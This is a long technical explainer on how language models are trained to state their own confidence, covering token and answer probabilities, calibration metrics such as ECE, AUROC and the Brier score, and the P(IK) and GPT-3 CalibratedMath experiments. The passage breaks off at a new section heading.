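# Training language models to state their own token probabilities and answer likelihoods

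## What it means for a language model to report a probability

A language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one and adds it. It therefore has probabilities for everything it might write, but readers usually don't see them because most commercial systems return only the text. Since 2022, researchers have been training models to write a probability beside the answer, as in "Canberra, 80% confident". Papers often call this number verbalized confidence; a plainer name is stated confidence.

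A language model's stated confidence can describe how likely the model was to give this answer, or how likely the answer is to be correct. The same number can be an accurate estimate of one probability and far off for the other.

For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give the reply "Canberra" a probability of 0.50, "It is Canberra" 0.15 and "Sydney" 0.35.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

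Text goes into a model and comes out of it as tokens, units that are often a whole word or a piece of one. At each step the network turns the text so far into a list of scores, called logits, with one score for every token in its vocabulary. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the list has 50,257 entries, according to the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

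$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its token probability. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop in more detail. The output distribution is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens or, when the loop runs to the end, to possible full answers.

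$T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model chooses. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. In the Australian case, suppose for simplicity that "Canberra", "Sydney" and "It" are each one token, and that the model always continues "It" with "is Canberra". The three replies then have probabilities of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.35 at temperature 1, and about 0.63, 0.06 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. Close to temperature 0, the model almost always answers "Canberra". The probability of "Sydney" is therefore defined only for a given temperature.

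Temperature also acts on the logits after the network has computed them, so it is an odd thing for a model to report on. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, which they count as a minimal example of introspection.

### Why the report is a new computation

Suppose the program draws "Sydney", which had a probability of 0.35. The text now contains the word but not its probability. To get a stated confidence, the program has to run the network again on the longer text, and *PatchLens* (2026) explains that each run uses only the model's weights and the text.

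The model produces the percentage the same way it produced the city. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training stated confidence, takes the logits of the tokens from 0 to 100 after the prefix "Confidence: " and applies a softmax to them, which gives a probability for each number the model might write. The model now has one distribution over replies about Australia and another over percentages, and nothing in the network's design ties the second to the first. It could easily put most of its probability on "95" after any capital city, because the text it learned from is mostly written in a confident tone.

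When the model writes its percentage, it can still access the computation that produced the 0.35, though it may not have learned to use it. Attention is the component that lets later positions in the text read from the internal states at earlier ones, and programs keep what it needs from those states in the key-value cache. A prompt document in *Latent Introspection* (2026) argues from this that nothing in the architecture stops a model from reporting on its past states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network's state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Even pasting the answer back in as text therefore loses nothing, because the same tokens recreate exactly the same state.

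### What the number could be about

The narrowest probability a model could report is that of a single token, and it can mislead badly. "Canberra" has a token probability of 0.50 at the start of the reply, but a probability of 1 after "It is", because this model always continues those words with "Canberra". Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the effect of the preceding text in real models. They fixed the answers of five open models to four sets of questions and compared the average probability of the answer's tokens in different contexts. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Describing a number as "the token probability of the answer" is therefore incomplete without the prompt.

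For a whole string, the token probabilities multiply:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_j P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_j$ is the $j$th token of the reply. "It is Canberra" gets 0.15 × 1 × 1 = 0.15. But that is the probability of one wording, and few people asking about Australia care about the wording. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, put the objection this way: a model's log-probabilities (the logarithms of these numbers) express uncertainty over tokens, whereas a person who says "probably" is expressing uncertainty about a claim.

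The answer probability repairs this by adding up every wording of the same answer. If $G$ is the set of strings that mean Canberra, then

$$P(G \mid x) = \sum_{s \in G} P(s \mid x) = 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65$$

and Sydney keeps 0.35. The sum can change which answer comes out on top. If the 0.65 were spread evenly over three wordings, each would have about 0.22 and "Sydney" would be the most probable single string, although the model would still name Canberra almost twice as often. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave this effect its name. In one of their examples a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the correct option on the list is "Whirlpool bath". It loses probability to "Bathtub", which is just as good an answer but is not on the list. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as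 the probability of all the synonyms together minus the probability of the listed one.

A complicated claim can be worded in too many ways to list, so researchers usually estimate an answer's probability by sampling. They ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, a share known as self-consistency. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) draw 20 further answers, use another language model to judge which of them contradict the original, and subtract the contradicting share from 1. For "Sydney", about 13 of the 20 would contradict it, which gives an estimate of 0.35. With only 20 samples, this estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

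Faithfulness is agreement between the stated confidence and the model's own distribution, whether or not the answer is right. When the model has said "Sydney", a faithful report is 35%. (A report of 65% would be accurate about Canberra, which is not the answer the model gave.) For a reply that makes one claim, Yona and colleagues score faithfulness as

$$1 - |d - c|$$

where $c$ is the sampled estimate and $d$ is the probability that a reader would give the claim, going only by how the reply puts it. A flat "Sydney", with $d$ near 1, scores about 0.35. "Sydney, 35% sure" scores about 1.

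Whether an answer is correct depends on the world. Suppose that, across all questions, the answers the model gives with a share of 0.35 are right one time in five. A faithful report after "Sydney" is then 35%, while a calibrated report is 20%. The two match only if answers with a given share are right that often. This model's answers are right less often, so it is overconfident.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduces two other terms for probabilities of correctness. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction made before any answer is given, and its target is the share of sampled answers that are correct. For the Australian question, that target is 0.65, since Canberra is the capital.

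### Calibration and how to measure it

Let $p_i$ be the stated confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

for every value of $p$ that the model states: its 70% answers are right 70% of the time. With finite data the usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

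$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their mean confidence. Lower is better. A bin full of faithful 35% reports on answers that are right 20% of the time adds a gap of 0.15. Papers do not all draw the bins alike: Kim and Kang use ten of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of predictions, so it is risky to compare an ECE from one paper with an ECE from another.

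A serious limitation of ECE is that it doesn't measure whether a model gives higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that gets 60% of a set of questions right and writes "60%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But that number can't help anyone decide whether to believe the model when it says the capital of Australia is "Sydney", because it would write the same 60% after "Canberra".

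AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) exposes this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The model that always writes 60% gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Suppose its accuracy is 90% on one half of the questions and 30% on the other, and it learns to write the right number for each half. Its ECE is still zero, but its AUROC rises to 0.81. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten would not change it, even though they would no longer match the model's accuracy.

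Language models are often well calibrated but mediocre at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) finds AUROCs of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 across the literature on realistic factual questions. It also simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong a quarter of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. That model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5% by staying silent when unsure.

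The Brier score responds to calibration and ranking together. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Writing 60% everywhere scores 0.24 in the case above, while the model with the two well-placed numbers scores 0.15. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. In symbols, if $S(p, y)$ is the penalty for stating $p$ when the outcome is $y$, and $q$ is the true chance of being right, then for every $p$

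$$q\,S(q,1) + (1-q)\,S(q,0) \;\le\; q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)$$

When $q$ is 0.20, the average squared error is 0.16 if the model states 20% and 0.1825 if it states 35%. Scoring rules like this are attractive as training rewards because the average penalty is lowest when the model states $q$. Binned calibration error lacks this property, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge of the version they use. A model trained on calibration error alone could end up stating 60% for every question if it answers 60% of them correctly.

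### Two explanations of a report that works

Suppose that training succeeds, and a model that used to write 95% after everything now writes numbers that fit.

A language model that states a probability may be reading its own distribution. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the model could form a distribution over answers inside the network when it sees a question, then map a probability of, say, 0.8 to the words "I'm 80% confident". Kumaran and colleagues, borrowing from research on human decisions, call this a first-order account because the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence.

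The model may instead have learned a separate predictor, which estimates correctness or difficulty without drawing on its output distribution. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their own P(IK) training might have taught the model how hard questions are in general. After thousands of graded answers, a model could learn that its answers about capitals tend to be wrong when the biggest city is not the seat of government, and write 20% after "Sydney" without using the 0.35 from its output distribution. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting correctness is largely a skill of this kind, which a model learns from records of past successes and failures and can apply to other models too. Yona, Geva and Matias worry about a cruder version, in which the model hedges whenever the question contains a rare name.

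A separate predictor can still be very useful. Someone deciding whether to believe "Sydney" is better off with 20% than with 35%, wherever the 20% came from. But the explanations lead to different expectations for a subject on which the model had no graded answers. A model that reads its own distribution can still do so there, while a learned pattern about capitals may be useless. The report is evidence about the model itself only if it comes from reading the distribution.

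Four kinds of evidence can help tell the two apart. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the findings so far on models' access to their own states as mixed.

Researchers can check whether a model's stated numbers follow its own probabilities or its accuracy by using questions where the two differ. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.35, but answers it gives that probability are right only 20% of the time. If it states 35%, that suggests it is reporting its own probability. A stated 20% is harder to interpret, because training on correctness could teach a model to use its 0.35 to estimate the lower accuracy. A close match to the model's own probabilities can also mislead. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models give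 those sentences. They warn that similar models have similar probabilities, so a report may match a model's own probabilities only because it matches those of similar models.

Binder and colleagues train a second model on examples of the first one's behaviour and test whether it predicts the first as well as the first predicts itself. If it does, the first model's self-predictions can be explained without private information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a predictor built on one model also does well on another. They therefore looked separately at the questions where the models disagreed. Even if a model clearly predicts itself better than another model does, this shows only that it has some private information, which could be a signal that it successfully recalled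 a fact rather than information about its output distribution.

One test is whether a model's stated probability changes when its token probabilities do. Further training could raise the probability of the answer "Sydney" from 0.35 to 0.80 without including any examples of stated confidence. A model that reads its distribution should then report about 80%, while one that estimates how hard the question is would have no obvious reason to change its report. Binder and colleagues use this design to test models' predictions of their own behaviour. They change a model's answers by training it on another model's, then ask it about itself again. However, the extra training may also alter a predictor that doesn't read the distribution.

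A probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained on a model's internal activations, can show that the answer probability of 0.35 is present at the position where the model writes its percentage. To show that the model uses this probability, researchers also have to alter the activations and see whether the percentage changes. The percentage may well depend partly on the answer probability and partly on a learned estimate of the question's difficulty.

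## A classifier for whether a model knows the answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested P(True) and P(IK) on four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as chatbots. The team could get P(True) directly from these models but had to train them further to get P(IK).

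### P(True): judging a proposed answer

To compute P(True), the researchers sample an answer from the model at temperature 1 and paste it into a new prompt as a "proposed answer". The prompt offers two options, (A) True and (B) False, and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). This token probability reflects whether the model judges the answer to be true, and it can differ from the probability of generating the answer. For example, a model that assigned "Sydney" a probability of 0.35 could then assign "True" a probability of 0.05 or 0.9.

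The format developed from multiple-choice tests. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt showed them the options with letters, partly because a letter is a single token, so its probability isn't split among different wordings. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

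Models judged their own samples less well than options that people had written. With a fixed prompt of six worked examples, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated, with almost every arithmetic answer scoring above 0.5. Putting 20 graded examples from the same task in the prompt improved calibration much more than it improved AUROC.

Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped. In the example about the third president of the United States, the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. The list gives the model a small sample of its own output distribution as text, so the gain is not evidence that the model can access that distribution internally. The gain was smaller for computer programs and worked maths solutions, probably because two long samples seldom match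 closely enough to compare.

Later results for P(True) are mixed at best. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models on questions about tables. One of them, Google's Gemini, scored 0.507 with P(True) and 0.812 when asked to state its confidence. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) uses P(True) with small open models and treats it as a probability of being correct only after recalibrating it on graded answers.

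### How the P(IK) training works

P(True) estimates whether a claim about the world is true, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, while P(IK) estimates how often the model will answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital.

To build the training data, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 to each question in TriviaQA, a large public trivia dataset. The prompt began with ten other questions and their answers, so that the samples would follow a format that could be graded by string comparison. Each sample became one training example, which paired the question with the label "I know" if the sample was right or "I don't know" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers out of 30 therefore appeared in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

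Thirty copies with contradictory labels may look clumsy, but they teach the right number. The training minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label. If $k$ of the 30 samples are right and the classifier outputs $p$, the total loss for that question is

$$L(p) = -\bigl[k \log p + (30-k)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = k/30$, so the best output for 20 right answers is 0.67. The logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. With only 30 samples, the share of right answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when the model is right about half the time. The labels are therefore noisy, and the researchers found they needed unusually large batches of 7,680 examples.

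The researchers added a value head to the network, a small extra output that turns the internal state at a given position into one number and is independent of the logits for the next token. They trained the head only at the last token of the question and normally read it there, but it exists at every position, so they could also track how P(IK) changes word by word through a question.

They had also tried asking the model how confident it was that it could answer the question and training it to write 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They hoped that examples in the prompt would greatly improve these written answers on new subjects. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they dropped the idea, though they thought it worth returning to. That same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to write its confidence.

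The written version may be harder to train. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to train models to write a confidence before they start reasoning. The target was again the share of samples that are right. In one comparison run, the model wrote only this early confidence. On maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.681 and the 30-billion-parameter model reached 0.508. The larger model's calibration error was only 0.023 despite its low AUROC, so it had probably learned to write nearly the same number every time.

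Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, whereas a probe leaves the network unchanged. This training could have added useful information to the network's internal states, so a good P(IK) score doesn't show that the original model had the information in a usable form.

It may also leave a classifier that describes the model as it was before the training. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, list P(IK) among the methods whose developers did not compare the model's problem-solving before and after the training. In their own experiments, they trained six open models to write, before attempting a problem, whether they would solve it. After fine-tuning on the bare labels, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science, while reinforcement learning preserved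 essentially all of it. A separate value head may do less damage than training the model to write labels, but taking the answers from an untouched copy of the original model would be safer.

### What counts as knowing

The target of P(IK) is the total probability the model's output distribution gives to correct answers, so computing it requires an answer key. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" every time puts all its probability on one answer, but its target is zero. To predict that zero, a classifier has to use information other than the model's confidence.

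On trivia questions, the spread of a model's answers is a useful clue to whether it knows the answer. In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues report drawing 200 answers per question and estimating their entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. Questions that the model got right had lower entropy on average. On programming problems, however, entropy became a worse guide as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

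The target can also be high when the model knows nothing. Owain Evans pointed out that on "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", a model that picks numbers at random from that range is right about three times in four. P(IK) predicts whether the model will answer correctly, which the word "know" describes only loosely.

### From trivia to other tasks

On TriviaQA questions outside the training set, the 52-billion-parameter classifier was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then tried it on four other kinds of task: supplying the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA), school-level maths word problems (GSM8K), plain arithmetic, and writing short Python functions. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on all the tasks except GSM8K.

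| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA alone | AUROC, trained on all except GSM8K | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA alone | Brier score, trained on all except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

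For these scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the samples are right. This makes the Brier scores a little harsh, since a classifier that outputs exactly 0.67 for a question with 20 right answers still gets a squared error of 0.11.

The order of a classifier's scores can transfer to a new task even when their level doesn't, as happened with arithmetic. A classifier trained only on trivia separated the sums the model would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the classifier whose training included arithmetic. The trivia classifier was underconfident on most of the new tasks. Rescaling its scores using a few graded examples could correct this.

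Rescaling would do little for LAMBADA, where the trivia classifier also ranked passages poorly, at 0.606. It gave nearly all of them low scores, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. LAMBADA passages look nothing like trivia questions, and the classifier seems to have treated them all as unknown to the model.

Three of the four new tasks were now in the training data, so the second classifier's scores on them show only that it can learn those tasks, not that it transfers better. Only GSM8K tests transfer, and AUROC there rose from 0.624 to 0.752, which is encouraging. But the classifier went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so more varied training changed the direction of the calibration error without removing it. The GSM8K Brier scores are not very informative, because the model failed most of the problems and a classifier can do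 well by giving low scores throughout.

When the researchers trained the classifiers on trivia alone, larger models generally had higher AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. They were also better calibrated on trivia. The researchers tested only the largest model on GSM8K because the problems were too hard for the others.

Maths word problems have remained difficult for these classifiers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) applied the same method to Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained the classifier on a set of science questions called ARC. On SciQ, also a set of science questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.893, close to the 0.921 of a classifier trained on SciQ. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it reached 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, against 0.693 with GSM8K training. Each item pairs a question with a candidate answer, so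 the classifier predicts whether the model will judge the pair correctly, which is easier for the model than answering an open question.

### Source documents and hints

P(IK) can change with the text that comes before a question, which suggests that the classifier learned more than which questions are obscure. When Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, even though the training had included no such articles.

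P(IK) also rose on average across TriviaQA questions when the model was given the relevant Wikipedia pages. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. These results are good evidence that the classifier doesn't react only to rare names. But it could still be recognising that the passage and the question share a topic, without drawing on the model's probabilities for the answer. The researchers also didn't report how much more often the model was right with the article present, so although P(IK) clearly moved in the correct direction, it could have moved by the wrong amount.

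Hints for GSM8K problems make a stricter test, because a hint can be on topic and still be wrong. The researchers used correct worked solutions, cut off at different points, as good hints. P(IK) rose as more of the solution was shown, and it rose more steadily for the classifier with broader training than for the one trained only on trivia. Bad hints, which were the model's own worked solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, produced lower scores than good hints but still partly misled the classifier. Solutions to a different problem lowered P(IK).

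An ideal P(IK) should probably fall after a bad hint, since a model that follows wrong reasoning is likely to get the wrong answer. To get this right, the classifier has to check the maths to some extent, or predict that the model won't check them. Its partial success suggests it could do a little of this. The drop for irrelevant hints shows that extra text before the question doesn't raise the score by itself.

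### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

A classifier that only predicted how difficult questions are in general could pass every test so far, so these results don't establish whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows. To address this, Kadavath and colleagues used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

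The two models mostly answered the same questions correctly, so the useful comparison is on questions that only one of them got right. In the TriviaQA test set, A alone was right on 650 questions and B alone on 826. On the questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 from A's classifier and 0.409 from B's. On those that only B got right, it was 0.408 from A's classifier and 0.477 from B's. Each classifier's average was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions only its own model got right than on those only the other model got right.

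If both classifiers measured only a shared difficulty, neither should have given higher scores to the questions its own model got right. One might give higher scores than the other overall, but it would do so on both sets. So P(IK) does contain some information specific to the model, but not much, since 6 points is a small difference for questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

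The gap could also arise without self-knowledge, because each classifier was trained on its own model's graded answers. If model A is bad at questions about pop music, its classifier could learn that from the grades, and so could any other network trained on the same grades.

The second experiment varies the model being fine-tuned separately from the model whose graded answers it learns to predict. The researchers fine-tuned both A and B to predict A's success, then fine-tuned fresh copies of both to predict B's. If a model has private access to its own knowledge, it should learn to predict its own success better than the other model does.

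| Starting network | Predicting A's success (AUROC / Brier) | Predicting B's success (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 / 0.1491 | 0.8460 / 0.1582 |
| B | 0.8631 / 0.1497 | 0.8717 / 0.1443 |

A classifier trained starting from model B predicted whether B knew the answer better than one starting from model A, by 0.026 in AUROC. The starting model made no difference when predicting whether A knew the answer. Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging, and found similar results on just the questions where the models differed.

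One way to read the table is that B has private access and A has none, which would be odd for two networks of the same design. It could also be that B is a slightly better starting point for any such classifier, and that each model has a small advantage on itself. Write $g$ for B's general advantage and $h$ for the advantage of predicting oneself. For A's success the two work against each other, and for B's they add up:

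$$h - g = 0.0002, \qquad h + g = 0.0257$$

Both are about 0.013. On this reading, self-prediction adds roughly one point of AUROC, which is tiny compared with the 0.86 that either network reaches with its own grades or the other's. The gain could also be noise, since it comes from a single pair of models. Xiao and colleagues later found no such advantage in models of about 70 billion parameters.

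This design was unlikely to find a large effect. A and B were trained on the same high-quality dataset, so much of the information in one model about what it remembers would also apply to the other. Fine-tuning the whole network could also help a classifier that starts from the wrong model close the gap. A small advantage therefore shows that a classifier can do nearly as well without private information, but doesn't prove that such information is scarce.

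A good score on familiar questions is weak evidence for self-knowledge. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of predicting whether open models would answer TriviaQA questions correctly. One was a probe on the model's activations at the end of the question, and the other used only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor did better for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, its AUROC was 0.852, against 0.804 for the probe. When both predictors were moved to questions about which country a city is in, the probe did better for all six models. On GSM8K, neither was much better than chance.

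The activations evidently contain information that transfers between factual subjects and is missing from the text summary. That information could still be a better measure of how well known a city is, which would help predict what any model knows.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, could separate a problem's general difficulty from its difficulty for the model because they used competition maths problems with records of student performance. They trained probes on the model's state just before it began to answer. The probes for student difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with it, while those for the model's own success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, the probes for the model's success predicted its failures better than the student records did. The model's state therefore contains both kinds of information, but general difficulty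 is easier to read from it, so a classifier trained on right and wrong answers may well rely on general difficulty.

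## Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as ordinary text after its answer, without the extra output that P(IK) needs. They believed they were the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues at Facebook had set a partial precedent in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020). They used a separate predictor to estimate whether a chatbot's replies were correct, then used its predictions to control how much doubt the chatbot expressed. GPT-3 wrote both the answer and the confidence, so it is harder to tell where its confidence came from.

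### The questions and their labels

Arithmetic suited the experiment because GPT-3's mistakes differ from people's. GPT-3 outscored most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people on questions like 2 × 3 × 7, so it couldn't get the right confidence percentages by imitating how sure people sound. The researchers built a test suite, CalibratedMath, with 21 tasks, including addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number. They divided the tasks into sub-tasks by number of digits and format ("1000" or "1,000"). They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because smaller models got so few questions right that answering "0%" every time would have been reasonably well calibrated.

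The training set, called Add-subtract, has seven of the tasks and 109 sub-tasks. For each sub-task $T$, the researchers generated 100 questions and took GPT-3's answers, choosing the most probable token at each step. The label was the share of those answers that were right:

$$\hat{p}_T = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{q \in T} y_q$$

where $y_q$ is 1 if GPT-3 answered question $q$ correctly and 0 if it didn't. If GPT-3 got 61 of the 100 right, all 100 examples had the label "61%", including the 39 with wrong answers. This produced roughly 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a percentage.

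These labels can be far off for a single question. GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low-confidence label even though the model gets it right. In slides for a talk, Lin and colleagues call the label a "proxy objective". *ConfTuner* later criticised such labels for assuming that all questions in a group are equivalent.

Lin, Hilton and Evans used supervised learning, which trains a model on fixed target outputs, partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service made it easier. A reader of a post about their paper on the forum LessWrong asked why they hadn't trained on whether each answer was right, and wondered about scoring every percentage the model might write and averaging the scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. One of the team replied that training on right and wrong answers would have required reinforcement learning. In 2025, *ConfTuner*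 used essentially the reader's weighted average, without reinforcement learning.

The labels were a weak training target because matching them more closely did not always improve the Brier score. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions right in a sub-task labelled 50%. Stating 100% confidence in the right answer and 0% in the wrong one would give a perfect Brier score, but the labels train it to state 50% for both. After about 2,700 examples, the Brier score on the training answers had stopped improving, although the model was still getting closer to the labels. The researchers stopped training at that point, after using about a quarter of the data.

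### Results on new kinds of arithmetic

The main test set, Multi-answer, has questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks is 65% on Multi-answer, against 21% on Add-subtract, so a model that keeps writing the low percentages it saw in training will be underconfident. The other test set, Multiply-divide, has questions with a single right answer and is somewhat harder than Add-subtract.

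Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with three alternatives. The first was the normalised log-probability of GPT-3's answer, with no further training. For the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to write "True" or "False" after its answer and took the probability of "True", which amounts to a trained version of P(True). The third was a constant baseline, which gave every answer the single probability that scored best on the training set. The paper reports MSE, which is the Brier score, and MAD, which is the ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

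| Method | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: ECE | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (numbers) | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer's log-probability | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Trained True/False | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence clearly does best on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide, it has the worst ECE of the four methods, more than double the constant's, and its Brier score is about the same as the constant's. The trained True/False probability does much better there, but it was trained on labels that marked each answer right or wrong individually. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from writing a percentage and how much comes from training on sub-task averages.

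The win on Multi-answer is also less impressive than it looks, because the constant comes from a harder training set. For a constant $c$ and an accuracy $a$, the ECE is $|a-c|$ and

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (a-c)^2$$

Solving these for the constant's scores gives an accuracy of about 0.58 on Multi-answer and 0.18 on Multiply-divide, with $c$ at about 0.26. A constant of 0.58 would have scored 0.244 on Multi-answer, slightly worse than the 0.220 for stated confidence. Most of GPT-3's lead over the baseline could therefore come from stating higher confidence on an easier test. That is still an achievement for a model with no graded examples of these questions, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-3 could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

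Even this improvement depends on the training set. When the researchers trained on Multiply-divide instead, stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.363 on Multi-answer, compared with 0.374 for the log-probability and 0.401 for the constant. Stated confidence still did best, but all three did worse than writing "50%" every time, which would have scored 0.25. The Multiply-divide labels include hardly any values above 50%, and GPT-3 seemed to write a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in its training data, so it could hardly have written enough high percentages, whatever information it had about its answers.

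### Numbers, words and arbitrary names

The paper's second results table compares stated confidence with simpler predictors. In that table, stated confidence has Brier scores of 0.290 on Multi-answer and 0.127 on Multiply-divide, compared with 0.220 and 0.155 in the first table. The scores differ because the tables use different trained models. An appendix with results for both models shows that the first table uses one that writes percentages, while the second uses one that writes one of five words. Each word covers a range of 20 percentage points and is treated as the midpoint of that range.

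For the verbal confidence labels, the researchers used the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" throughout, because these worked very slightly better than "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". GPT-3 evidently gained nothing from the ordinary meaning of "high confidence". This and its apparent failure to write unseen percentages suggest that it learned to sort questions into the categories in its training data more than to use a scale.

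The version that uses names does worse than the one that uses percentages on Multi-answer and better on Multiply-divide. Lin and colleagues say the two perform similarly, but the differences are large enough to matter.

### Whether GPT-3 copied its log-probabilities

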